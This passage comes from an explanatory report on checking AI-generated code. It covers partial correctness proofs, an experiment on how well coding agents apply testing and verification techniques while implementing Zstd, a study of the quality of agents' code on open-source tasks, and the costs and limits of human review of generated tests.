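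A proof may also cover much less than full correctness. For example, it might show that a program running a single thread cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It would not show that the program computes the right answers, or cover larger inputs or multiple threads. This would still be a much stronger result for memory errors than fuzzing can give, because a fuzzer tries only some of those inputs.

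### How well agents use these techniques

Telling an agent to use one of these techniques may not be enough. In September 2026, the programmer Dan Luu reported an experiment with agents running GPT-5.6 Sol in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* The agents had to implement Zstd, a data compression format, from its published standard, without the tests or internet access.

Luu compared 26 instructions about testing, including "Use property-based testing", the names of several proof tools, "Make no mistakes" and no extra instruction. Each had 80 runs at each of two effort levels, for a total of 4,160 runs. The main measure was the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

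No technique stood out. Agents with no extra instruction did better than average, and those told to make no mistakes did about as well. When Luu told agents to write tests before the code, they wrote about twice as many tests but produced worse programs.

The agents mostly used the techniques badly. The table gives examples, each from 160 runs.

| Instruction | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Differential testing | 135 runs made some comparison, but none wrote two full implementations. When agents wrote a part twice, they tended to put the same bug in both versions. |
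| Fuzzing | Most inputs were random bytes, which the program rejected as invalid. Ten runs generated well-formed random inputs, and about half of those found real bugs. |
| QuickCheck, a library for property-based testing | 63 runs checked only one property. |
| Mutation testing | Agents seldom planted faults in any systematic way. |
| Kani, a tool that checks properties of Rust code | One run found a significant bug. |

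Some agents using Verus, another proof tool, proved statements that only repeated their own assumptions. These proofs were valid but established nothing about the program.

One recurring mistake was reading a sequence of bits in the wrong order. Some agents had recognized this risk and written a test for it, but the test used a palindrome, which is the same in both directions. Another feature used four streams of data, and agents tested it with four identical streams, so the test could not show whether the program had mixed them up. Like a sorting test without repeated numbers, these tests ran the right code on inputs that could not expose the fault.

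A short set of instructions by Luu, tested separately from the 26, got the highest score. In it, Luu told agents to list likely mistakes and choose inputs on which a right and a wrong interpretation would give different results. Luu also advised them to rederive difficult parts in a fresh session, but they almost never did. Luu warns against reading much into the ranking because many of the differences could be due to chance.

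The experiment mostly measures what happens when a user names a technique and leaves the agent to apply it. It doesn't show that the techniques are ineffective when skilled people use them, and Luu reports that agents do better after a person sets up a sensible testing structure. Most of the evidence comes from one model and one task, although a smaller comparison on the email protocol IMAP gave similar results.

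### Human review

A human reviewer can use knowledge that nobody has put into a test or a specification. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that the projects could not use without changes, because its test coverage, formatting or general quality was poor. Tests of the code's behaviour would miss such problems. The sample was small and the agents date from early 2025, so the study is weak evidence of how often current agents' code has these problems.

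Reviewers can also act as the oracle for generated tests. *Harden and Catch* describes a test meant to check that a new product starts with an empty list of suppliers. The test uses the Python expression "not locs", which is true if the list is empty but also if it is missing, so the test could pass on code that already has a bug. Before adding each generated test to the code, Meta therefore asks an engineer to confirm that it should pass.

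This takes time. According to *Harden and Catch*, companies typically aim for a first human response to a proposed change within about eight hours, whereas a test suite may take minutes. False alarms take up more of reviewers' time, and engineers may abandon a tool that raises too many. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta suggest finding as many bugs as possible while keeping at least 80% of the reported failures genuine. That would let some bugs through to save reviewers' time.

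Acceptance rates also vary between teams of reviewers. Meta's engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed from the system that plants privacy faults, but the rate was 90% for the Messenger team and 56% for the WhatsApp team. Foster and colleagues suggest that the teams may have different standards. The tests covered different code, so the gap could also reflect differences in quality.

Careful reviewers can also miss errors. In an earlier study, reviewers examined Nopol's patches by hand and judged five correct. Tests generated by Yu, Martinez and colleagues later failed on three of the five. Two of the researchers then re-examined those three patches and concluded they were wrong.
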